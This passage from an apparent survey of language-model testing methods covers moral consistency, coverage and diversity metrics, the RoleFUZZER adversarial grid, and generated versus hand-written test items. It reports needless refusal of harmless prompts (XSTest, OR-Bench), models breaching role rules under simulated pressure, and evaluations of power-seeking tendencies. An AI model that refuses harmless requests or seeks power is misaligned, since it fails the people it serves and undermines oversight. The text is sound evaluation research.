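The discussion so far has assumed that a model should be consistent when the facts are the same. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues reject this as a general rule in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (2026). They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency is justified and desirable in some cases under each. They think consistency is worth having but can be outweighed, so a model may depart from it for recognisable moral or contextual reasons, as long as it makes those reasons transparent. They call recent benchmarks misguided, and potentially counterproductive, for treating consistency as an unqualified good.

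A model can give inconsistent answers without doing anything wrong. It might help one student argue for a ban on hunting and another argue against it. It might give two friends with the same evenly balanced dilemma different recommendations, each with good reasons. Or it might change its advice after a user raises an objection it had overlooked. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether a model keeps a stable stance across pairs of prompts that frame a controversial issue in opposite ways. A model that helped both students well could do badly on such a test.

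The best reply is to test only for inconsistencies that no reason could justify, and to check separately that the model responds to good reasons. Tennant and colleagues do both. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face, to simulate 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In each conversation, the user described the dilemma, gave one consideration for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the considerations, whether they came in one message or two, and whether the user had already expressed a preference. In some conversations the user also changed the subject to the weather, and in others added a relevant fact, such as that someone who had been advised to expose a resort's unethical practices had no internet connection and was leaving in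 two hours.

A judge rated each final answer from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Remarks about the weather did not change any model's answers. New relevant facts moved the answers in the appropriate direction, by up to 0.66 points on the everyday dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's answers moved least, and on the dilemmas for AI agents they shifted by only 0.15 when the new fact favoured the action. A test that rewarded only consistency would have scored the model well for these small shifts, even though the new facts were relevant.

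The models were less consistent when the order of the considerations changed. Swapping them reversed the recommendation for or against the action in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. The average effect was significant only when the considerations came in separate messages, and in that case the models gave more weight to the last one. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, so they can't tell how many of these reversals would have happened without the swap. But random variation would not favour the later consideration, so the order must have caused some of the reversals.

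A user's stated preference had a smaller effect. GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models moved towards the user's view by an average of 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

The effect of order would fail Stenseke and colleagues' own criteria, which require any departure from consistency to rest on a reason that the model can state openly. "I advise against it because you mentioned the drawback second" is not a reason anyone would accept. An option's label and the position of the instructions are equally unacceptable reasons for a verdict to change. The comparison with arithmetic needs a small correction, though, because Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. When the considerations are almost evenly balanced, a slight shift is enough to reverse the recommendation, which is a less serious fault than getting 1 +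 3 wrong.

The objection is stronger against some of the other tests. A change of narrator or an added confession may give a model a legitimate reason to reconsider, so a tester would have to check each flip before counting it as a violation. The objection is strongest against the oracle that Ma and colleagues propose, which penalises a model for changing its advice in response to a criticism. If the criticism is good, the model was right to change its advice.

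## What coverage measures

A campaign that finds few violations is hard to interpret, whichever oracle the tester used. The target may behave well, or the tester may have asked about Anna's weekend 240 times. Testers report coverage to help readers tell these apart. It is a fraction:

coverage = items in a declared set that the tests exercised / all items in the set

The tester has to choose the set of items to cover and a rule for deciding when a test has exercised an item. Either choice can affect the coverage figure more than the tests do.

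### Branches, neurons, values and rules

Testers of ordinary software usually measure coverage as the share of the program's branches, the alternative routes a run can take through the code, that their tests exercise. Branches are useful for this because different testers can list the same ones for the same program, and because a bug can't appear until its code runs. A language model runs much the same code on every question, so testers have looked for other things to count.

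Coverage can be measured over a model's neurons, the small units of a neural network that each output a number. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. In its experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 58, 76 and 84 percent of the neurons in three networks.

Later papers cast doubt on the measure, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many test sets with the faults they revealed, and concluded that coverage was a poor indicator of faults. One newer coverage measure rose with the number of faults in only 3 of 30 configurations. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of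 Deep Neural Networks*, found that generating inputs to raise coverage worked less well than gradient-based methods, which calculate how to alter an input so that the network's answer changes.

Most of that work used image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They made small edits to 5,000 inputs that a model had handled correctly. Some edits were harmless, such as changing "How" to "Htow", while others, such as changing "medicine" to "medicwne", made the model give a wrong answer. If neuron coverage detected errors, the harmful edits should have raised it much more than the harmless ones. Averaged over the coverage measures they tried, harmless edits raised coverage by about 5 percentage points and harmful edits by only about 0.3 points more. Nearly all of the increase came from the inputs being new.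 Steering the generator towards higher coverage produced only 3 to 5 percent more inputs that the model got wrong.

The results also show that neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as covered. With the same inputs, Llama 2's coverage was 97 percent at a threshold of 0.25, 60 percent at 0.5 and 37 percent at 0.75. BERT's was 100 percent at the lowest threshold, so no further test could have raised it. For normative questions, another problem is that nobody knows which neurons, if any, correspond to keeping promises. Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't provide.

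A tester can instead list things that people recognise as morally relevant, such as the 3,307 values from which Zhang and colleagues built their questions. These form

3,307 × 3,306 / 2 = 5,466,471 pairs

Their sample of 150,000 pairs covers only 2.7 percent of all possible pairs, but it covers much more of other sets. Each value appears in about 91 of the sampled pairs on average, so the sample almost certainly includes every value. The values also belong to a hierarchy, and one of its levels has 26 categories. These form 351 pairs, counting each category paired with itself, and the sample probably includes all of them.

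| Declared set | Size | Share covered by the 150,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 3,307 | 100% |
| Pairs of categories | 351 | About 100% |
| Pairs of values | 5,466,471 | 2.7% |
| Combinations of three values | About 6 billion | 0% |

These figures are all correct, but a coverage percentage is almost meaningless without its denominator. The largest set isn't necessarily the best denominator, because many of the 5.47 million pairs must be near-duplicates. A tester who covered 2.7 percent of them may have covered most of the conflicts that matter.

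The clauses of a specification make a more manageable set. A tester can record which of the 197 testable rules in OpenAI's specification each question tests, and so find the rules that no question reaches. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* counts a documented safety claim as covered if at least one prompt applies to it, and found that the benchmark prompts it used covered 17 of 29 testable claims. A result with no failures would have given no evidence about the other 12. However, by that definition a single easy prompt covers a claim as fully as a thousand hard ones. Covering each clause separately also leaves out conflicts between clauses, and 197 rules form 19,306 pairs.

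### Coverage and diversity

Coverage is measured against a list, such as the rules in a specification, while diversity depends only on how different the tests are from one another. Questions about medical records, school reports and bank statements are fairly diverse, but they may test only the rule on confidentiality. A template such as "May I break the rule on [topic]?" can cover every rule in a specification with nearly identical questions.

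A common measure of diversity is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It estimates how many really different items a set contains. For n questions, the calculation is:

1. Rate the similarity of each pair of questions from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Testers usually use a score based on meaning, such as cosine similarity.
2. Put the ratings in an n × n table, with 1s on the diagonal because each question is identical to itself, and divide every entry by n.
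3. Calculate the table's eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. These are n numbers that sum to 1. If the questions are all alike, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. If they are all unrelated, each eigenvalue is 1/n.
4. Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where a term with λᵢ = 0 counts as 0.

With two questions of similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Suppose Anna's question and one about a forged sick note have a similarity of 0.6. The eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is

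exp(−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2) = exp(0.50) = 1.65

The two questions therefore count as about 1.65 different ones. Two identical questions would score 1, and two unrelated ones would score 2. The calculation becomes slow for large test sets. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that computing time generally grows with the cube of the number of items, so ten times as many questions can take a thousand times as long.

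The score can only be as good as the similarity ratings. Changing "party" to "funeral" in Anna's question makes it a different moral case but barely alters the wording, so the two versions will probably get a high automatic similarity rating. Changing Saturday to a week in Lisbon might produce a low rating because the topic is new, even though the moral issue is the same.

### RoleFUZZER's grid

RoleFUZZER uses both kinds of measure. Ghate and colleagues built its grid with three dimensions. The first is what the user wants done, which can be finding information, processing information, getting step-by-step guidance or creating content. The second is how the user goes about it, which can be by being sociable, building shared understanding, managing the system or managing the conversation. The third consists of the four principles in the role's specification, which for a tutor are academic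 integrity, confidentiality, staying within the teaching role and respecting individual differences. The grid has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. A student who jokes with the tutor while asking it to write an essay falls in the cell for content creation, sociability and academic integrity.

The user behaviours come from a published taxonomy of 57 types of request, based on 1,200 conversations between people and AI systems. Ghate and colleagues condensed these types into the 16 combinations. A grid with all 57 types would have had 228 cells, and the same conversations would very likely have covered a smaller share of it.

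Besides the target, the system has four parts, all played by the language model GPT-5-mini:

1. The planner picks a cell and writes a scenario for it, with a user whose goal conflicts with the principle.
2. The simulated user writes a message. It receives the target's replies but never the judge's grades, so it can't adjust its messages to earn worse ones.
3. The monitor checks that the message is plausible and fits the scenario. If not, the simulated user tries again, and after three failures the conversation ends. The monitor also labels each accepted message with one of the 16 behaviours, and may add a note steering the next message towards the planned cell.
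4. The target replies.
5. The judge grades the reply against all four principles.

After every round of 30 conversations, the planner receives the updated grid and the grades. Throughout a campaign, it bases 15 percent of conversations on unsteered seeds, mostly excerpts from real chats. The share for neglected cells falls from 40 percent at first to 25 percent by the last round, while the share for mutations of scenarios that drew bad replies rises from 45 to 60 percent. Some mutations make the user more or less insistent, and the others keep the same pressure but change the setting, for instance from calculus homework to an essay.

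Ghate and colleagues tested three models (Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5) in five roles: tutor, financial advisor, job interviewer, villain in a game, and an agent that updates customer records. That made 15 campaigns, each with 240 conversations. Every campaign covered at least 89 percent of the grid, and 12 of them covered more than 98 percent. When the researchers removed the grid and asked the planner to invent difficult users, the same number of conversations covered 39 to 69 percent. Picking cells at random also covered most of the grid, but where it passed 90 percent, it took an average of 193 conversations to do so, compared with 116 for the full method.

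A planner with a list of cells unsurprisingly reaches more of them than a planner without one, so the researchers also used measures that don't refer to the grid. The Vendi score of the simulated users' messages was 19 percent higher with the grid. When an algorithm sorted conversations into 32 clusters by meaning, the users reached 27 of them with the grid and 19 without it. The researchers also clustered the turns in which the judge had recorded a breach, and counted each cluster as a failure type. The campaigns with the grid reached 26 percent more failure types.

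The last figure is the most important, since the purpose of the search is to find failures. But different clusters can reflect the same weakness. If a tutor gives away the answers to a calculus problem and to a history essay, the algorithm may put the two turns in different clusters because the subjects differ, even though the mistake is the same. More varied users would then produce more failure types even if the target had no additional weaknesses. People would have to read the clusters to find out how often this happened.

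The searches found large differences between models. As a tutor, Qwen3-32B clearly breached academic integrity in 84 percent of conversations, compared with 28 percent for Gemma 4 and 41 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. When playing a villain, Qwen and Gemma often ignored the player's signal to stop (58 and 62 percent), whereas Claude usually respected it but broke character in 73 percent of conversations. These rates don't apply to real use because the planner designed the scenarios to cause trouble.

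### Human checks of the simulator and the judge

All of these results depend on language models playing users and grading replies. To check the simulated users, four graduate students rated 80 conversations (about 610 turns), with at least two raters for each. They rated how natural the user's messages were, whether the user stayed in role, and whether each message responded to the target's previous reply. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.91. Ghate and colleagues did not ask the raters whether the simulated users were representative of real ones, and do not claim that they were.

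Coverage also depends on the monitor's labels, because a cell counts as covered once a conversation aimed at its principle contains one accepted message with the right label. The raters found that the user had acceptably reached the intended type of request in 94.5 percent of cases, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the gap between 89 and 69 percent.

The judge agreed with a human rater 76.1 percent of the time on a three-level scale of full adherence, partial deviation and clear breach, and two human raters agreed with each other 77.0 percent of the time. When the only question was whether a reply was a clear breach, the figures were 90.7 and 91.0 percent. The judge seems to be about as reliable as another person, but 91 percent agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because most replies followed the principles. If raters found a clear breach in 9 percent of cases, a judge that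 never reported one would also agree with them 91 percent of the time.

A better check was possible for the agent that updates customer records, because a program could inspect which records had changed. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with the program was between 0.86 and 0.89 on three principles, where 1 is perfect. On the fourth it was only 0.14, mainly because the agent had skipped steps, which the program could not detect from the records.

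The raters also found 13 cases in which the judge reported a clear breach that they agreed was not there. In 10 of these, a real breach had occurred earlier in the conversation, and the judge attributed it to a later reply. As Ghate and colleagues point out, these 10 errors do not affect the share of conversations with a breach. Such errors can affect the grid, though, because the later reply may belong to a different cell. That cell then appears to cause violations, and the planner may allocate more of its budget to it.

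### Full coverage with every serious failure missed

Suppose a tutor model seriously breaches its rules in one conversation out of 200, whichever cell the conversation belongs to. This is a realistic rate. As a tutor, Gemma 4 clearly breached confidentiality in 0.5 percent of conversations, or about one conversation in the whole campaign. A tester now visits each of the 64 cells once. The probability of seeing no serious breach is

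0.995⁶⁴ = 0.73

In nearly three out of four such tests, the tester can truthfully report 100 percent coverage and no serious breaches. If the tutor has 10,000 conversations a day, about 50 of them will still contain a serious breach.

More visits would help, but a tester needs about 600 conversations in a cell to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs there 0.5 percent of the time. The whole grid would need more than 38,000. A RoleFUZZER campaign has 240, which is fewer than four per cell if each conversation counts towards only one cell. Ghate and colleagues sensibly leave cells with fewer than three conversations blank when they map violation rates. Reporting the number of visits to each cell would be more informative than reporting coverage alone.

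Some failures would go undetected no matter how many times each cell was tested. Suppose the tutor protects a student's grades from classmates but reveals them to anyone who claims to be the student's parent. The grid has no entry for who the user claims to be. If the planner always makes the user a student, 600 conversations in each confidentiality cell will miss this failure, even though it happens every time someone claiming to be a parent asks. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the grid also has no axis for emotional pressure. Coverage can't reveal what is missing from the grid, so testers also need to read real conversations and complaints to find out what to add.

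### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

The best evidence that coverage helps comes from ordinary software. In *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied two collections of programs that researchers use to compare fuzzers. They repeatedly split each collection into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on one half by branch coverage and by bugs found, and measured how well each ranking predicted the ranking by bugs found on the other half. A score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. On Google's FuzzBench, rankings by coverage scored 0.63 and rankings by bugs scored 0.37. On Magma, a collection with 138 known bugs, the scores were almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.60.

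Coverage predicts bugs better than bug counts do because bugs are rare. A fuzzer's count on a few programs depends heavily on luck, whereas a program has thousands of branches. Confirmed violations of a specification can be rare too, which makes coverage an attractive way to compare generators of test questions. But branch coverage works partly because a bug is tied to particular code, and a model's failure isn't tied to a cell in the same way. A tutor that reveals grades may do so in 12 of the 64 cells, and visiting the other 52 won't uncover the failure.

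RoleFUZZER's 26 percent result is encouraging but limited evidence for language models. Besides changing coverage, the grid gave the planner descriptions of user behaviour that it would otherwise have had to generate, and these might have helped even without any record of visited cells. A stronger test would use the same generator throughout, vary only how much of the grid it covers in a fixed number of conversations, and have people count the distinct failures. Until someone runs this test, it is reasonable to use coverage to find neglected areas, but not to assume that a campaign with 98 percent coverage finds more failures than one with 89 percent.

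### What a clean result allows

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* labels a claim "no counterexample observed" when its tests find no violation, and avoids the word "verified". With the right kind of sample, it is possible to be more precise. Suppose each conversation has a probability p of containing a violation. If n conversations are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5 percent:

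(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean conversations, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below 1 percent. After 240, the limit is 1.25 percent. A clean result means little when the sample is small. By the exact formula, four clean conversations in a cell rule out only rates above 53 percent, and one rules out only rates above 95 percent.

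The bound holds only if the conversations are a random sample from a stated population and the oracle would have caught any violation. It applies only to that population. If a tester draws 300 questions at random from the 2,400 versions of Anna's template and finds no violations, it is likely that fewer than 1 percent of answers to all 2,400 are violations. This result does not bound the violation rate for users who want to hide a loan. A bound for real use requires a random sample of real conversations.

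The Good–Turing estimate addresses a different question, namely how much behaviour the tester has yet to see. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed it from ecologists, who use it when they survey insects in a rainforest. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. The estimate is

probability that the next observation is a new species ≈ species seen exactly once / number of observations

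In software testing, a "species" can be a path through the program. For a language model, it could be a kind of answer, such as a flat refusal or a suggestion to find a replacement. Suppose a tester samples 300 conversations at random and finds six kinds of answer that appear only once. The chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 6/300, or 2 percent. If no violations have appeared so far, and any violation would count as a new kind, the chance of a violation in the next conversation should be at most about 2 percent.

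The number of kinds of answer that appear only once depends on how finely the tester sorts the answers. A tester who separates answers by small differences in wording will find hundreds of such kinds, while one who uses two broad categories may find none and conclude that there is nothing left to discover. The paths through a program depend less on the tester's judgement.

Even for programs, the estimate can be far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches over a thousand new pieces of code. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They correct this by counting the runs that contain at least one item seen only once, instead of counting the items. The example has three such runs out of 100, so the estimate becomes 0.03. On real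 programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size. The same correction would suit long conversations, since a single one can contain several new kinds of answer.

Guided search causes a more serious problem, because the 3/n bound and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that the chance of each outcome stays the same, while a guided search changes it in response to earlier results. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. Suppose a tester samples 100 conversations at random and finds five kinds of answer that appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 5/100, or 5 percent. The tester then uses guided search to run 400 tests on mutations of one prompt, and all of them draw familiar answers. If the same five kinds have still appeared only once, the estimate falls to 5/500, or 1 percent, although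 the tester has learned nothing more about the other conversations.

Böhme's 2018 experiments with AFL on six programs found that the estimates were fairly accurate despite the bias. But they predicted what AFL would find if it kept running, whereas a tutor's operator wants to know what future students will encounter. To find that out, the tester can set aside part of the budget for randomly chosen conversations and analyse them separately. The unsteered 15 percent of a RoleFUZZER campaign comes to 36 conversations, but these are not a random sample of users, because the researchers selected the seeds for relevance to the role. Even if they were, 36 conversations without a violation would show only that the violation rate was probably below 8 percent.

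## Generated inputs compared with hand-written cases

A person might write a few dozen good test cases for a rule in a day, while a language model can write thousands. Several research teams have run both kinds on the same models, and the results often differ. Usually one kind is harder than the other, or tests something slightly different from what its writers intended.

### The cost of writing and checking

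*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) presents BenchMaker, a tool that writes test items at an average cost of half a cent each. Models' scores on these items correlated at 0.95 with their scores on human-annotated test sets.

Checking an item costs far more than generating it. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write reading-comprehension questions, paid people to answer them, and kept the questions on which at least two of three people agreed. The 1,242 answers cost $1,744, or about $4.20 per question, which is more than 800 times the cost of writing one with BenchMaker. A tester who has people check every generated item therefore loses most of the saving, and so has a reason to check only a sample or have another model do the checking.

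### XSTest and OR-Bench

Two test sets for needless refusal show what can go wrong when models do the checking. A model refuses needlessly when it declines a harmless request, usually because the request resembles a harmful one.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the 250 safe questions in *XSTest* by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke" in a question about where to buy a can of it. Others are about how to kill weeds or about a fictional character's private details. The researchers drew ideas from dictionaries and GPT-4, varied the vocabulary within each group of 25, and never used the same ambiguous word twice. They also made small edits to the safe questions to produce 200 unsafe ones, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They labelled the models' answers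 by hand, and two labellers agreed on 94 to 98 percent of them, depending on the model.

XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, note that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its questions properly. They built a set of 80,000 prompts in three steps:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with relatively few safety restrictions, writes 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as privacy and violence. After the removal of duplicates, these are the seeds.
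2. The same model rewrites each seed as five prompts that look harmful but are not.
3. Three other models judge each prompt, and a prompt enters the set if most of them consider it safe.

Mixtral's first rewrites were repetitive. It kept moving the harmful act into a film or adding the word "legal" until the researchers told it to avoid both. The final prompts are more varied. Two prompts from the same category have an average similarity of about 0.55, on a scale where unrelated prompts score about 0 and a question about killing mosquitoes and one about killing bedbugs score 0.77.

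Newer models answered most of the 80,000, so Cui and colleagues also selected a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFuzz*, then asked 20 volunteers to judge a tenth of this subset and a tenth of XSTest, together with the answers of five small models. In this table, a refusal counts as needless only if most of the volunteers considered the prompt harmless:

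| | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of volunteers who found a prompt harmful | 17% | 53% |
| Needless refusals by Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 13% |
| Needless refusals by Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 32% |
| Needless refusals by Phi-3.5 Mini | 0% | 14% |
| Needless refusals by Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 5% |
| Needless refusals by Mistral 7B | 0% | 1% |

The volunteers found about half of the OR-Bench sample harmful, although every prompt in it was supposed to be safe. Harmful prompts labelled as safe make a cautious model look worse than it is. On average, 76 percent of the volunteers thought that Gemma 2 had refused an OR-Bench prompt, but needless refusals made up only 32 percent. The hard subset still produced more needless refusals than XSTest in four of the five models. The XSTest figures are rough because the sample apparently contained only 18 prompts, as every figure is a multiple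 of one eighteenth.

Cui and colleagues estimated that only 1.8 percent of the prompts their judges accepted were harmful. That estimate and the volunteers' verdict can both be right, because the researchers chose the hard subset by looking for refusals, and models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. Suppose 1.8 percent of the 80,000 prompts, or 1,440, are harmful. If at least three large models refuse a third of these and 0.65 percent of the others (both rates are invented for illustration), the hard subset will contain 480 harmful prompts and about 510 harmless ones. The harmful share would then be nearly half in the hard subset, compared with 1.8 percent in the full set.

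The volunteers may also have had a stricter idea of harm than the researchers. Nearly all objected to a question about how to express controversial opinions online without being detected, which a dissident could have good reason to ask. They split evenly on a question about making a convincing replica of a university degree as a stage prop.

A guided search that looks only for refusals would collect harmful prompts in the same way. ORFuzz, the tool that Zhang, Wang and colleagues built after their survey, therefore includes the harmlessness of the prompt in the score that steers the search:

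reward = (probability of a safety refusal − probability that the prompt is harmful + 1) / 2

When the target refuses a prompt, the reward is about 0.5 if the prompt is harmful and nearly 1 if it is harmless. A classifier that the researchers trained on the volunteers' answers estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful. With this reward, about 7 percent of the generated prompts drew needless refusals, more than twice the rate of the other generators they tried. However, the researchers used the same classifier to count the successes, so the measured rate depends on the 20 volunteers' views of harm.

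### Valid items are often easier

Generated prompts can be valid. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, have a model write harmless questions on sensitive subjects from Wikipedia pages, and discard any that fail checks on scope, label and quality. When two people reviewed 200 of the prompts on needless refusal, they and the intended label all agreed in 99 percent of cases. The researchers compared models' scores on these fresh prompts with their scores on a fixed collection of older tests. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that some of the models answered. All of them have newer successors by now:

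| Model | Older tests | Fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 99.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 82.3% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 | 87.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 79.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 67.2% | 67.8% |

All 14 models in Deniz and colleagues' main comparison did better on the fresh prompts. Nine of them answered at least 96 percent, so their scores are hard to tell apart. The models still rank similarly on the two sets, with about four pairs in five in the same order. So most models did well on the prompts that people found valid, and the hard subset of OR-Bench was difficult partly because many of its prompts were not valid.

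Gill and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared generated questions with human ones. They tried to reproduce two respected test sets, CondaQA, which tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies, and DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities. The instructions given to the original human writers worked badly as prompts, so the researchers rewrote them several times. They also had the model write eight questions at a time and then filter out the unsuitable ones. In the end, 73 percent of the CondaQA-style questions and 89 percent of the DROP-style ones met the original guidelines.

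Sixteen researchers in language processing compared human and generated items without being told which was which. They often preferred the generated ones, which followed the guidelines more closely. Yet the generated items were usually easier for models. On DROP, GPT-4o scored 62 out of 100 on the human questions and 85 on the generated ones, and the other four models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions. GPT-4 Turbo, which had written those questions, didn't gain noticeably more than the others, so familiarity with its own style is unlikely to be the main reason. Gill and colleagues suggest that human writers interpret the guidelines more freely and that this makes their questions harder. They also wonder whether their step-by-step prompts and filters made the generated questions more valid but also easier.

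The two versions of CondaQA also ranked the models differently. On a measure that requires correct answers to all four variants of a question, Llama 3.3 70B came first of five on the human version and last on the generated one. The scores are based on only about 43 groups of questions in each version, so chance could explain much of this change. The difference in difficulty on DROP is much better supported, because it appears in all five models.

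Neither test set covers normative questions, where an item is easy if the rule obviously applies. The safest way for a model to get a case about deceiving relatives past a filter that discards anything doubtful is to make the deception blatant. Anna's excuse would probably pass, but a version in which she really does have a slight headache might be discarded, even though it would reveal more about the target.

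### Opposite results from two versions of one test

Generated and hand-written questions can produce different results for reasons other than difficulty. In 2022 Perez and colleagues published a dataset from Anthropic that tests models for tendencies such as seeking power or wealth. People wrote roughly a third of its 24,500 multiple-choice questions, and a language model wrote the rest on the same 16 topics. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares the two parts. If they measured the same tendencies equally well, a model should give similar answers to both. On average, however, GPT-3.5's results differed by 14 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25 percent of the human-written questions about power and 88 percent of the model-written ones.

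Both parts contained bad items, such as questions with missing text, wrong answer keys or answer choices that gave a hint. When GPT-4o mini graded every question from 1 to 10, the model-written ones averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. These scores are a model's opinion, and its instructions favoured questions that put the target in a situation over those that ask what it prefers. Still, they suggest that a tester can't assume 25 percent is the true figure just because people wrote those questions.

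Much of the gap probably came from the questions' topics. A newer model given the same definitions and examples reproduced the human results to within 2 or 3 points, but only after the researchers extracted the main topics of the human-written questions, including human supervision and the American presidency, and told the model to use them. A model might decline to run for president and still choose to check its own code without supervision. "Seeking power" covers both behaviours, so each group of writers had in effect tested a different part of it.

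The post also describes an easy way to find unusable questions, whether generated or hand-written. The tester tells a model to give the most power-seeking answer it can, and then the least, because a question that always gets the same answer can't measure a tendency. If the model can't produce both, the question may be unclear, the answer key may be wrong, or the model may refuse to answer at all.

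Even careful human writing doesn't ensure that a test predicts behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists had developed and validated for people. They compared the scores with what the models did in ordinary tasks:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words.
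- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race.
- For morality, the models gave advice on realistic dilemmas, and GPT-4o assessed which values the advice supported.

Scores on the questionnaires were related to one another as theory predicts, so models that scored high for sexism tended to score high for racism too. But none of the questionnaires predicted behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism the correlation was negative, so models that expressed less prejudice on the questionnaire tended to show more of it in the tasks. One plausible explanation is that training teaches models to reject openly sexist statements but has less effect on the adjectives they choose for a reference letter. Counting words from a list is a crude measure of sexism, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain. Even so, it is clearly better to test for bias in reference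 letters by having models write them.

### Prompts from real requests

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models favour one side when they help people write about political issues. Earlier tests had mostly used multiple-choice questions, which few users ask. *IssueBench* instead uses templates based on actual requests to generate many realistic prompts.

The researchers started from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to language models. Keyword and language filters left 408,100, and GPT-4 picked out 32,100 that touched on politics. An algorithm grouped these by meaning, and the researchers went through the groups and extracted 212 issues. GPT-4 also identified 8,700 requests for help with writing. Four graduate students turned these into templates by replacing the issue with a blank and removing any slant, but leaving everything else alone, including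 misspellings such as "poeem". This gave 3,916 different templates. With a neutral, a positive and a negative wording of each issue, the total is

212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts

The team tested eight models on a reduced set that used 1,000 of the templates. Even with neutral wording, each model took one stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, although its usual stance was neutral on 69 of these. A few hand-written questions per issue could not have distinguished a consistent stance from a reaction to one wording.

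IssueBench builds its prompts from real templates and real issues, but the combinations are often artificial. One template asks for a "very bad and chaotic" rap, and a program pairs it with domestic violence as well as cryptocurrency. IssueBench also weights every issue and template equally, regardless of how often people use them. The results therefore measure how stable a model's stance is across many kinds of request, but not how often users receive a slanted text.

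### Scenarios that point out the moral problem

Real requests also differ from most test cases in that nobody has marked the moral problem in advance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 37 used artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems, 24 used staged everyday scenarios, and 14 used cases from real life, with some overlap. By their assessment, only one paper required models to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. In the others, the experimenter had already picked these out, which the survey compares to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model".

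Anna's question, for example, mentions a promise, a party and a lie, and almost nothing else, so a model is unlikely to miss the moral issue. A real user in Anna's position might paste in a week of messages and ask for help planning her Saturday. The messages would mention her brother's move once, between a dentist's appointment and a joke about parking. To give good advice, the model would first have to notice that accepting the party invitation would break a promise.

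Hand-written cases have this fault just as much. XSTest's questions are single sentences, and philosophers' dilemmas leave out irrelevant detail on purpose. Generators may have an advantage here, because a model can write the week of messages in seconds, while a person would need an afternoon. But the answers become harder to score. If the target plans a pleasant Saturday and never mentions the brother, it may have missed the promise, or it may have considered the promise and treated it as the user's own business. A follow-up question about the promise would point it out to the target, so the tester has to score the first reply before asking.

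Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information. Single prepared questions rarely allow for this, since nobody is there to answer the model. A simulated user can answer follow-up questions, such as whether a brother has anyone else to help him, which is a good reason to generate conversations instead of isolated prompts.

### Recognising a test

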